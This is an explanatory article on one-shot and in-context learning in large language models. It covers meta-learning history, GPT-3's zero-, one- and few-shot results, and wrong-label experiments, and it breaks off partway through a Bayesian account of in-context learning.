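# One-shot learning in large language models and how it compares with learning in agents and children

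## What counts as learning from one example

One-shot learning means picking up something new from a single example. In machine learning, the phrase was first used in image recognition. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) defines it as learning a class from one labelled example. The paper gives the example of a child who can generalise the concept of a giraffe after seeing one picture in a book, whereas the best neural networks of the time needed hundreds or thousands of pictures. Researchers later applied the phrase to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user types one worked example into the prompt and the model treats further cases the same way, although nothing stored in the model has changed. Some researchers doubt that this is learning at all, and comparing it with what a child does on hearing a word once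 requires careful definitions.

### Tokens, weights and context

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), has 175 billion weights.

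Training works by prediction and correction. At each point in a training text the model assigns some probability to the token that really does come next, and the training program turns that probability into a penalty, the loss. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\theta}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $x_{t+1}$ is the next token and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss is about 0.7; at 5% it is about 3. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this loss. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens of text. Whatever the model retains from this process is in-weights learning.

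The context is the text available to the model when it predicts: the prompt, the conversation so far, and the part of the answer it has already produced. Its maximum size is 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 and far larger in current models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every example the model is to use must fit within this limit.

When somebody uses a trained model, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Unlike in training, nobody supplies a right answer, so there is no loss to reduce and the weights don't change. An example in the prompt can still alter the output because it is part of the input. In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by information in its context, while its weights stay fixed.

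Aalto University's course page *In-context Learning* describes a model that was asked to translate some Finnish words. It wrote "kahvi -> coffee" on one attempt and "kahvi - coffee" on the next. Given one example with hash signs around each word and a smiley at the end of the line, it formatted its next answer in exactly the same way. Once the example is removed from the context, the model has no trace of it. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. A chatbot can still have a "memory" feature because, as Aalto University explains, the application saves some text and puts it back into later conversations.

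The statement that the weights stay fixed needs two qualifications. First, context acts like a small, temporary weight change, even though the stored weights stay the same. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of these networks) with some context gives the same result as running it without that context but with slightly different weights. Second, some newer systems do update their weights during use, a technique called test-time training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on this technique and describes it as a fast-growing middle ground between fixed weights and ordinary training. An example may have a lasting effect on such a system, so its results need to be interpreted separately from those of systems with fixed weights.

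### Zero, one or several demonstrations

A demonstration is a worked example of a task, placed in the context as an input with its answer. Brown and colleagues set the terms that most later work uses. In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction and no demonstrations. A one-shot test adds one demonstration, and a few-shot test adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their work. The count includes only demonstrations in the context. Some earlier writers had called all of these tests "zero-shot" because no weights changed, which is one reason older papers can be confusing.

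The one-shot gain is the score with one demonstration minus the score with none. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 68.0% one-shot, a gain of 3.7 points. This is a net figure, so the demonstration may have helped on some questions and hurt on others. On certain tasks the gain is negative. The zero-shot prompt already includes an instruction, so a demonstration adds little when the task is easy to describe in words. A small gain can therefore mean either that the model learned nothing from the example or that it had nothing left to learn.

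### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", can let a network learn a new task while its weights stay fixed. The idea existed well before large language models. A system is trained on many tasks so that it becomes quick at the next one. A slow outer loop changes the weights over thousands of tasks, while a fast inner loop adapts to one task. The inner loop can run entirely in the network's temporary activity, with no weight change.

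The idea of learning to learn goes back at least to Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987). According to his later account, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020), the thesis used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by variation and selection, to evolve better methods of genetic programming. In the early 1990s he built networks that could modify their own weights. *Meta-Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes these networks as very difficult to train.

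The version closest to today's prompting came from Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, receives an input $x$ and has to output the matching $y$ of a hidden function. At the next step it receives a new $x$ along with the correct answer to the previous one. Each episode uses a new function from the same family, such as the quadratic functions of two variables. The network therefore receives the answers as input, just as a language model receives demonstrations in a prompt. After enough training, it gets better at a new function within the episode even when its weights are fixed.

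In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) gave a network an external memory that it could read from and write to, and tested it on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each episode contained drawings of five characters labelled one to five, and the network received each correct label one step after the drawing. The researchers shuffled the labels between episodes, so a character that was "3" in one episode might be "5" in another. Storing the pairings in the weights therefore didn't help, and the network had to hold them in memory during the episode. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers stopped all weight changes and showed the network characters it had never seen. It labelled 82.8% correctly on a character's second appearance, after one labelled example, and 98.1% on the tenth. Human participants reached 57.3%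 on the second appearance, but they could not look back or take notes, and they had read some instructions, whereas the network had practised on 100,000 episodes.

The matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues made the inner loop explicit enough to write in a line:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i$$

The network compares a new image $\hat{x}$ with each labelled example $x_i$, converts the similarities into weights $a$, and uses them to add up the labels $y_i$. The outer loop trains only how the network measures similarity. The training rule was that "test and train conditions must match", so a network meant to classify from one example is trained on episodes with very few examples per class. Given one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, the network classified 93.8% of new drawings correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. On handwritten digits, the same network classified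 72% correctly, even though it had only ten classes to choose from. The outer loop produces a network that learns quickly within the family of tasks it was trained on, and performance drops as the tasks become less like that family.

All these systems had a purpose-built outer loop, with episodes, labels and a scheduled moment for using the labels. GPT-3's developers instead trained it to predict text, and it gained the ability to use demonstrations as a by-product. Brown and colleagues interpret this as meta-learning too, with training on text as the outer loop and an inner loop that happens while the model reads a single sequence. Ordinary text helps because it contains small repeated tasks, such as lists of questions with answers.

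Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) take this much further in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, arguing that any body of sequences in which earlier material helps predict later material will train some kind of in-context learning. After "Alex has a pet snake. Blake has a pet", a model that has picked up the parallel can predict an animal. To work out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase, a model has to link properties to objects it has only just read about. On this view, few-shot prompting falls partway along a range from simple memory and grammar to much more complex kinds of adaptation. One objection is that such a wide definition makes the word "learning" meaningless, and Lampinen and colleagues partly concede this. They reply that a model that reads a truly new definition and then answers questions with it has learned something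 by any ordinary standard, and that the simpler cases differ from this one in degree. That seems right for the new definition, but it is less convincing for prompts in which the model has seen everything before. The move from designed episodes to text also made it harder to tell whether material is new to the model. Santoro and colleagues knew their pairings were new because they had shuffled them, but nobody can be sure of that for a translation prompt given to a model that has read a large part of the internet.

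### A fact told once and a task shown once

"One-shot learning" can mean two different things, and papers on language models switch between them with little warning. The first is learning a piece of information, such as a name, a fact or the meaning of a word, after it is stated once. Someone told that a Gigamuru is a Japanese musical instrument has learned a new word in this way. The second is inferring a task from a single demonstration. A learner who sees "sea → mer" and then "bread →" has to guess that the task is translation into French, and can do it only if they already know the French word for bread.

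In a small test, Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to use invented words, such as "Gigamuru", in sentences. The prompt included one to five earlier words, each with a definition and a sentence, so they call the test few-shot for the task but one-shot for each new word. A good result is evidence that GPT-3 can learn a word from its definition, but little evidence that it can infer a task from one demonstration.

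Research on how children learn from one example has mostly been about words. In fast mapping, a child forms a first link between a new word and its referent, the thing it stands for, after one or a few exposures. The natural comparison is with a model that reads a new word. A model that picks up a task from a demonstration is closer to a child or robot that watches an action and copies it.

### Four questions to ask of an experiment

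To compare results as different as these, it helps to ask whether the information was new to the learner, whether the example itself caused the change, whether the learning extends to new cases, and whether it lasts.

An example may identify a task that the model can already do, which is task recognition, or it may supply an input-output rule that the model did not have, which is task learning. Brown and colleagues treat these as the ends of a spectrum, with translation near recognition and invented words near learning from scratch. Experimenters can make it more likely that they are testing task learning by inventing the material, shuffling the labels, or searching the training text for the test items. One such search for 2,000 three-digit addition problems found 17 of them, but even an unseen sum is a new instance of a familiar task. Novelty is harder to establish with children, because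 no one has a record of everything a child has heard.

When one example improves a model's performance, it is hard to establish why. The example shows the layout of the answer, the topic and the range of possible labels, and any of these may cause the gain. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) says that part of the improvement from few-shot prompting in general may come from recognising the format of the prompt. A better control is to remove one part of the input and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues trained a network to choose between two options with unknown probabilities of reward, and it learned within each episode which option was more likely to be rewarded. When they removed only the input that reported the reward, performance fell to chance.

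The measured benefit of one example also depends on the baseline. The memory network of Santoro and colleagues scored 36.4% on the first appearance of a character, before it had any example to learn from, while blind guessing among five labels gives 20%. The network had apparently learned to rule out labels that already belonged to other characters. One example then added about 46 points to its score, whereas a comparison with guessing would put the gain at 63.

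A learner can repeat an example without being able to use it, so its ability to extend the example needs a separate test. Lampinen and colleagues describe a very modest form of generalisation, in which a network receives a list of numbers and reproduces it after a delay, even if the list never appeared in training. More demanding tests change how the information is presented, from an example to an instruction or a diagram, or change what the learner has to do with it, such as applying a rule learned on whole numbers to fractions. A single example also leaves a lot unspecified. In another exercise from Aalto University, one demonstration showed a model how to report the number of words and the longest word in a sentence. The model reported both correctly but also copied out the sentence, which the demonstration had not done.

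An example can stop being useful to a language model before it leaves the context, so duration covers both how long the example stays there and how long it helps. Rød and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Vicuna-13B answered every question about a short story when that story was alone in the context, but only about 75% when the context held eight stories. In their own small networks, earlier examples instead kept affecting predictions after they had stopped being relevant. The networks predicted a quadratic function less accurately after they had been given points from a linear one, and more linear points made the predictions worse.

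A learner has retained an example only if it can still use what it learned after the example is gone. A model with fixed weights and no saved text retains nothing. Children may retain the example, and so may systems that write what they read into their weights or some other store, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats as the defining feature of continual learning during use. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) proposes testing such systems by removing the original text, waiting, and then checking whether the system can recall the information, recognise it in other words and cope with a later contradiction, without damage to unrelated knowledge. It also proposes a comparison with the simpler alternative of saving the text and pasting it back into the prompt.

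## GPT-3 and the first large test of one-shot prompting

In 2020 Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on about 50 tasks, with no examples, with one and with several. Current models are far stronger, but the results are still useful because they cover every task at every model size, with and without examples.

### Eight models and three conditions

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which was ten times the size of any earlier model of its kind.

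Each prompt in these tests was a short text that ended where the answer should begin. For arithmetic it read "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:" and the model had to continue with 143. In the one-shot test, one solved problem, called a demonstration, came before the unsolved one. The researchers generally drew a new demonstration at random for each test question, so a one-shot score is an average over many demonstrations, good and bad. The number of demonstrations in the few-shot tests ranged from 5 for some long reading passages to 100 for scrambled words.

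"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tests one-shot prompting separately because it is closest to how people often explain tasks to each other. People who hire online workers to label data usually show them one finished example, and some tasks are hard to explain without any.

The largest model's scores on six tasks show how much the effect of one example varied. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The others are percentages of correct answers.

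| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | One-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | +3.7 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | +18.7 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | +22.7 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | +31.3 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | +37.1 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | −3.7 |

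### What the example supplied

In Romanian translation, one example gave nearly all of the benefit, and 63 more added less than a point. One translated sentence can't teach anyone Romanian, so the model must already have been able to translate. The smaller models' scores support this conclusion. Without an example, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20.2, slightly more than the 175-billion-weight model. With one example, even the 2.7-billion-weight model scored 30.6. The zero-shot scores were evidently a poor measure of how well these models could translate.

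The prompt's wording also changed when the example was added. The zero-shot prompt asked in words for the translation of a sentence, while the other prompts gave only the sentence and an equals sign. The 18.7 points therefore reflect both changes, and the published scores don't separate them.

Adding one solved sum to the arithmetic prompt, with the wording unchanged, raised accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%. A solved sum doesn't explain how to carry a digit, so the example probably showed the model what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues write that adapting to the task, or at least recognizing it, matters for these calculations. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating rather than looking up stored sums.

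The symbol task is the best case for learning from the example. The prompt asked the model to unscramble letters into a word, and then gave it something like "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l". The letters were already in order, so the model only had to drop the punctuation and spaces. The instruction left this out, but a demonstration shows it. Brown and colleagues argue that the model does appear to learn such tasks during the test, since it can rarely do them without examples and they are so artificial that they are unlikely to be in the training text, though they could not confirm this. The tasks are also hard for a language model because it receives text as tokens and has to work out the letters inside them.

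Examples barely helped when GPT-3 couldn't carry out the procedure. When asked to restore words spelled backwards, it got 0.09% right with no examples, 0.48% with one and 0.44% with a hundred. Reversing a word is at least as simple a rule as removing symbols from one, and a hundred examples leave little doubt about the rule.

A large gain can also occur without any useful ability. In the Word in Context (WiC) task, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing would score about 50%. All eight models scored exactly zero without a demonstration and close to 50% with one. GPT-3 gained 48.6 points but still did no better than chance. Since even guessing would score well above zero, the models presumably weren't giving their answers in a form that the scoring could accept, and the example corrected that. With 32 examples, GPT-3 still scored 49.4% on the official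 test.

### Why one example lowered the LAMBADA score

In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that a reader needs the whole passage to guess the word. GPT-3 got 76.2% right without a demonstration, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with fifteen. The one-shot score was lower than the zero-shot score in all eight models, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and in the smallest it fell from 42.7% to 22.0%. A few other tasks had lower one-shot scores too. On COPA, where the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 went from 91% to 87%, though a single difference of that size could be chance.

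In the demonstrations, Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions, with a line for the missing word and an arrow before the answer. They did this because nothing in an ordinary passage indicates that exactly one more word should follow, so a language model may give a high probability to a word that would begin a longer ending. They suggest that the models need several examples to recognise this pattern. A single example moves the model away from the ordinary prose it handles well but provides too little evidence of what the new layout requires.

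The results with fifteen examples support this explanation. Every model with at least 2.7 billion weights did better with fifteen examples than with none, but only one of the four smaller models did, and the smallest stayed at 22.0%. However, the researchers describe the blank as a device for use with examples, so the zero-shot test may have used plain passages. If so, some of the drop comes from the layout. Either way, a model can do worse with one example and better with fifteen of the same kind, so a negative one-shot gain doesn't show that it can't use examples.

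### How the gain changed with model size

Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models make better use of information in the context. The one-shot results at four model sizes support this for only some tasks. The figures are points gained or lost by adding one demonstration.

| Task | 125 million weights | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.0 | +4.6 | +9.5 | +3.7 |
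| Romanian to English | −1.5 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.7 |
| Two-digit addition | +1.3 | +11.0 | +57.6 | +22.7 |
| Three-digit addition | +0.1 | +0.4 | +14.0 | +31.3 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 0.0 | +1.6 | +5.7 | +37.1 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −6.0 | −3.5 | −3.7 |

Three-digit addition and the symbol task fit the conclusion well. The smaller models gained almost nothing from an example because they couldn't do the task in any condition. On two-digit addition, however, the gain fell by more than half between the two largest models. The reason is that the largest was already right 76.9% of the time and had only 23.1 points left to gain. It is more informative here to ask what share of the missing points the example recovered:

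$$r = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the zero-shot score and $s_1$ the one-shot score, both in percent. For two-digit addition, $r$ is 68% for the model with 13 billion weights and 98% for the model with 175 billion. The larger model made better use of the example, even though its score rose much less.

This correction doesn't work on every task. On TriviaQA, the share also fell, from 16% to 10%. An example trivia question with its answer can show the model that a short name or date is wanted, but it contains no information about the next question. The remaining errors occur mostly because the model never stored the relevant facts or can't retrieve them. Being better at learning from examples wouldn't fix those errors, so a low share doesn't indicate weak learning.

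Averages across tasks can hide all this. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests that includes WiC, one demonstration added 13.8 points to the smallest model's average and 10.7 to the largest's, with no steady trend in between. Some of these gains came from getting the model to answer in the right form, as in WiC. With 32 demonstrations per task, the smallest model gained 9.6 points over its zero-shot average and the largest gained 15.0. The few-shot results are therefore better evidence than the one-shot results that larger models learn better from context.

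### Six invented words

The GPT-3 experiments came closest to research on children in a small test with invented words. The prompt began with an example written entirely by a person, which defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and used the word in a sentence. The prompt then said that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 had to use the word in a sentence. It wrote about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles."

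The researchers continued in the same way with a yalubalu (a vegetable like a big pumpkin), a Burringo (a car with very fast acceleration), a Gigamuru (a Japanese musical instrument) and "to screeg" (to swing a sword at something). Each new definition followed all the earlier definitions and their example sentences, including the sentences GPT-3 had written. The test was therefore one-shot for each word but not for the task itself, since GPT-3 had seen one example of the task before "farduddle" and five before "screeg".

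All five of GPT-3's sentences were plausible. For the last word it produced a past tense, "screeghed", which nobody had shown it, though the sentence was odd: two people screeghed at each other and then went out for ice cream. Brown and colleagues did the test in one sitting and report every attempt, not just the good ones. They conclude only that GPT-3 appears to be at least proficient at using new words in a sentence.

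Even so, it is unclear how much of each definition the model used. In the Burringo sentence, a father drives one to work every day, which would suit any car, and the uncle's gift of a Gigamuru would suit any instrument. The model could have written both sentences using only the fact that one word named a car and the other an instrument. Five sentences without a scoring rule or a comparison condition can't show more than this. The researchers also mention the reverse task, working out a word's meaning from one use of it, which is usually what a child who overhears a new word has to do, but they did not test it. Later invented-word tests are more demanding.

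### The doubt about learning, and the search for test questions

Brown and colleagues couldn't tell from GPT-3's results whether the model was learning tasks from the prompt or recognizing tasks it had learned in training, and they listed this as an open problem. Later experiments tested this more directly by using deliberately wrong labels.

A simpler worry was that GPT-3 had read the test questions and their answers. The researchers had planned to remove such overlaps from the training text, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. Instead they flagged the overlapping test items afterwards, roughly those that shared any run of 13 words with the training text. They then compared the score on the whole test with the score on the unflagged items.

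In most cases the difference was negligible. On PIQA, a set of questions about how everyday physical things work, the search flagged 29% of the items, and the score was three points lower on the rest, so the researchers marked that result with an asterisk. For arithmetic, they searched for the problems themselves and found two of the 2,000 three-digit subtractions.

This makes it unlikely that most of GPT-3's scores came from memorised answers. It does little to resolve the larger doubt, because a search for copied questions doesn't detect tasks the model already knew from training. Even if no sentence in a translation test appeared in the training text, the model may have read thousands of other sentences next to their translations.

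### Whether demonstrations still help

After GPT-3, researchers found that models solved harder problems if they wrote out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers could prompt this with a demonstration that included the steps or with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Since the instruction could work without a demonstration, much of what a demonstration supplied was evidently a way of answering that the model could already use.

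Developers have since trained models to reason without needing a demonstration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes one method. DeepSeek started with a model trained mainly to predict text and had it answer mathematics, programming and logic questions many times. The training program rewarded correct final answers and a fixed response layout, and it made responses that earned above-average rewards more likely. DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no worked solutions to imitate because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

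Tests on recent models fit that account. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts that held eight worked examples, using several methods to pick examples suited to the question. In most combinations of model and test, the examples made no difference or lowered the score. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, did improve slightly with eight examples, and one selection method had a slight advantage with four or six, but varying the number of examples did not change the overall result.

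These results do not show that newer models are worse at learning from examples. GPT-3 needed a solved sum before it added two-digit numbers reliably. If a newer model adds them perfectly without one, its gain from the example is zero, and the test does not measure how it would use an example of something unfamiliar.

Stronger zero-shot performance can explain why a demonstration doesn't help a model, but not why it lowers the accuracy of some reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave such models complete worked solutions, selected for their relevance to each problem. On the 2025 AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%. The exact size of the AIME losses should be treated with some caution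 because an AIME paper has only 15 problems, but accuracy also fell on GPQA Diamond.

The examples were on topic, and they were written in the style of DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions some of the models had learned to reason from. An unfamiliar style therefore doesn't explain the losses. A model may follow the steps of a similar problem when the new one needs different steps, which would make a closely related example riskier than it looks.

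Demonstrations can also affect how long a model reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests of base models, which are text predictors that have not yet been trained as assistants. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, demonstrations with longer solutions generally led to better scores, though models differed. On harder problems the developers left demonstrations out because they could limit how long the model reasoned. Some base models, including one from the Qwen family, did well without them, while GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse. The best number of examples therefore depends on the base model, the difficulty of the problem and the length of the solutions in the prompt.

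All these tests use familiar kinds of problem, where an example adds little. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used a task in which the model must work out something new from the context. The task is based on a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which each point is named after a fruit. The model reads a walk from point to point and must say which fruit lies two steps to the right of a given one. The paper tested five shapes of graph and three commercial models: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The stronger models improved substantially with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% when given 32.

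The models could improve without understanding the graph by ruling out unlikely fruits. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the walk in the question. The models did clearly better with the walk intact, so elimination can't explain the whole benefit. However, the smallest number of demonstrations was two, and the researchers had turned reasoning off or set it low and limited each response to 16 tokens. The experiment shows that demonstrations can still help a current model when the task is new and it has to answer at once. It didn't test whether one demonstration would be enough, or whether the benefit would remain if the model had time to reason.

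## Wrong-label experiments and what an example tells the model

Putting wrong answers in the demonstrations can test whether a model learns a task from its prompt or only recognises it. Performance should drop if the model takes its rule from the examples, but may hardly change if it uses them only to identify the task.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried this on 26 datasets, 16 for classification (such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative) and 10 for multiple-choice tests. They used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. They tested each model with a "direct" method, which uses the probability of each label given the text, and a "channel" method, which uses the probability of the text given each label. They compared prompts whose demonstrations, normally 16, had correct labels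 with prompts whose labels were drawn at random from the possible ones and prompts with no demonstrations.

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did clearly better than with no demonstrations. The gap between correct and random labels stayed small when the researchers varied the number of demonstrations, though the fewest they tried was four.

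They then changed other features of the prompt one at a time. Replacing the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method but by at most 2 under the channel method. When the prompt contained only texts or only labels, so that no text was followed by a label, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. The examples therefore mainly supplied the kind of text to expect, the set of possible answers and the layout.

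The effect was strongest in MetaICL, a model with extra training on tasks presented as demonstrations. Under the direct method, random sentences paired with random labels from the correct label set gave it 95% of the usual benefit in classification. It had apparently learned to use the easy parts of a demonstration and ignore which label went with which sentence.

Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. They added that the models did learn under a broader definition, which includes adapting to the texts, labels and format.

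However, random labels are a weak test of the stricter claim. In a task with two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the prompt contains no consistent wrong rule for a model to follow. The researchers also tried labels that were always wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of its benefit in classification, but GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points. Random labels also had larger effects on some datasets than the averages show. GPT-J lost almost 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news.

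### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed a growing share of the demonstration labels, up to all of them. They still scored the model's answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the reversed rule would score well below 50%. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations per class, and they averaged the results over several classification tasks with 100 test questions each.

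The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was wrong, so it mostly gave the reversed answer. The accuracy of small models barely changed. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance, so the wrong labels stopped it from applying the usual rule but did not get it to apply the opposite one.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. A model can't rely on the meanings of these labels, so it has to learn the pairing from the demonstrations. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little. On two of the harder tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and detecting hate speech, earlier versions of OpenAI's Codex scored around chance and the strongest version scored above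 80%.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning meaningless labels but less likely to follow reversed ones. With meaningless labels, the smallest model improved by 9.6 points. With reversed labels, the tuned models never scored below chance, whereas an untuned PaLM scored as low as 31%. Evidently, a model can become better at learning new pairings while also coming to rely more on the ordinary meaning of its labels. This matters for current chatbots, which all go through similar training.

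### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed a way to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets, under three conditions. In the "gold" condition, the labels were correct. In the "random" condition, the labels were random, so only recognition could help. In the "abstract" condition, the researchers removed all instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They changed which symbol stood for which label in every prompt, because even a number can have associations from training. For example, the models tended to treat "0" as negative.

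With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 in the study, with about 350 million weights, beat chance by some 10 points after eight examples. With abstract labels, small models improved little with more examples, but large ones improved steeply. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones.

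The two conditions do not separate the abilities perfectly. A model that relies on the labels will be misled by random ones, so a flat score may reflect both better recognition and more harm from the noise. In the abstract condition, a model might recognise a familiar task, such as sorting by sentiment, and then only work out which symbol stands for which answer. Pan and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and accept that it could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

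Some later work supports distinguishing task recognition from task learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced them to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The heads linked to task recognition attend more to the demonstrations' labels, while those linked to task learning attend more to the question.

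### What accuracy misses

Accuracy records only which label the model ranked highest. In a two-label task, it doesn't change if the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 60%. For *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore repeated the random-label test and looked at the probabilities. They used every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the context.

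Random labels made the predictions of their largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, worse on all nine tasks. On a set of film reviews, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, equivalent to a probability about 40% lower. On one paraphrase task, it fell by only 0.04. Smaller models often showed no effect on the hardest tasks, but they could hardly do those tasks with correct labels either. The harm grew with the number of demonstrations, so a study that stops at 16 demonstrations and measures accuracy will tend to miss it.

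To test a relation that no model could have seen, the researchers used private messages that two of them had exchanged. The task was to identify who wrote each message. Training may have covered how writing styles differ in general, but it can't have covered how these two people write. All but one of the models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

With reversed labels, the models, including some far smaller than GPT-3, learned the reversed rule with better-than-chance accuracy, so the number of weights alone does not determine whether a model can do this. However, their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the model in words that the labels were reversed helped at first but not in the end. When the labels were "A" and "B", the models learned both pairings about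 equally easily, faster than reversed labels but more slowly than ordinary ones.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model came to follow reversed labels for financial news, but only after many more examples than it needed to take on a persona.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learned the reversed rule, but its main evidence for this is faulty. The study counts an override only when the model's answer matches both the true label and the reversed one. These labels always differ, so the count must be zero for any model. On two sets of film reviews, 51.6% to 52.6% of answers matched the reversed labels, and this is the useful evidence. Guessing would give about the same result, which resembles the largest GPT-3's fall to chance.

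### The Bayesian account

Random labels do little harm, while consistently reversed labels can change a model's answers completely. These results seem to conflict, but a theory that predates all of these experiments can explain both. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and form. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, which they call the document's concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it can work out the concept in the same way and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

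The model's prediction is then an average over all the concepts it knows:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The first factor is the answer a given concept would lead to. The second is how probable that concept is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the concept's prior probability (how probable it was before the prompt) multiplied by its likelihood (how well it predicts the prompt).

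Suppose a model considers only four tasks when it sees a film review followed by a label. The prior probabilities are 0.499 for sentiment, 0.3 for topic, 0.2 for naming the language and 0.001 for reversed sentiment, in which good reviews are labelled "negative". A label has a likelihood of 0.9 under whichever sentiment rule it fits and 0.1 under the other. Its likelihood is only 0.01 under topic or language, because "positive" is an odd answer to either task.

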